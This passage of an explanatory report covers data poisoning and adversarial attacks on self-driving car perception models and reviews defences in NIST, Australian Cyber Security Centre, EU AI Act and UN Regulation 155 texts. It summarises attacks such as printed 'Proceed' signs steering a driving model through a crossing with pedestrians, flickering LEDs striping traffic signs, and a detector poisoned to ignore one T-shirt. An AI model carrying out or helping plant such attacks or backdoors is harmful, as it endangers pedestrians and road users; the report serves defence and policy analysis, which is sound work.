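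The attacks on self-driving cars that make the news also tend to alter the scene. Ismail's article describes one from the University of California, Santa Cruz, that used printed signs. A sign reading "Proceed" could make a driving model go through a crossing with pedestrians on it, and such attacks succeeded in 81.8 per cent of simulated driving tests. Gupta and Passerone describe one that uses flickering LEDs to put stripes across a traffic sign in the camera's picture, although people looking at the sign see nothing odd. Both are evasion attacks rather than poisoning.

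The lack of documented cases offers only limited reassurance, because when poisoning makes a car misread a sign, the error looks like an ordinary mistake. Crash investigators often need the manufacturer's help to read the vehicle's recorded data, according to Fernández Llorca and colleagues. To establish poisoning, they would probably also need the training set.

### What official texts advise or require

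NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". It suggests limiting who can change training data, cleaning and validating it, and keeping verifiable records of its source. NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance, so carmakers don't have to follow it.

In more detailed guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends checking hashes when downloading a dataset and asking suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised material. It also advises storing data in a signed database where users can add entries but not silently change old ones. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the guidance says the developer should stop the run and investigate.

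The guidance is also relevant to image-scaling attacks. When a developer permanently resizes or crops a picture, the new version should be recorded as a separate entry with a note of the change. An auditor could then inspect the resized picture, but the advice does not cover pictures that a training program resizes temporarily as it loads them. Signature checks also will not detect poison that was already in the dataset when someone signed it.

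The European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour, and Digital Policy Alert's summary specifically mentions manipulated datasets and poisoned models. For AI in regulated products, the duty was due to start on 2 August 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start to 2 August 2028 for these products and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* reported that month.

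Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to type-approved cars, meaning models approved by the authorities for sale. The Act lists vehicle law among the product rules in Section B of its first annex. For high-risk systems under those rules, the text reproduced by ETO AGORA applies only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112, with a limited role for Article 57. Articles 102 to 109 amend the product laws to require the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules on AI safety components. Those changes could lead to protection against poisoning in cars, but only through rules written specifically for vehicles.

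*Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, a draft European standard catalogued by iTeh Standards, sets out measures against poisoned datasets and poisoned pretrained components. Carmakers could use it as a guide, although it is meant for high-risk systems generally.

EU rules for automated driving already require manufacturers to monitor how their systems perform in service, and they allow regulators to retest cars already on sale under a wide range of conditions. These checks might expose errors that a fixed test would miss. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a system to recognise the standard test dummies while it still failed on pedestrians in different clothes. A detector poisoned to ignore one particular T-shirt would also pass a test that used only those dummies.

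The main UN rule on vehicle cybersecurity, Regulation No 155, requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks during development, production and use, including risks from suppliers. A dishonest labelling firm could reasonably count as a supplier risk. But Fernández Llorca and colleagues caution that existing vehicle cybersecurity standards may not suit AI components. Approval authorities also still have no reliable test to show that a network has no backdoor.
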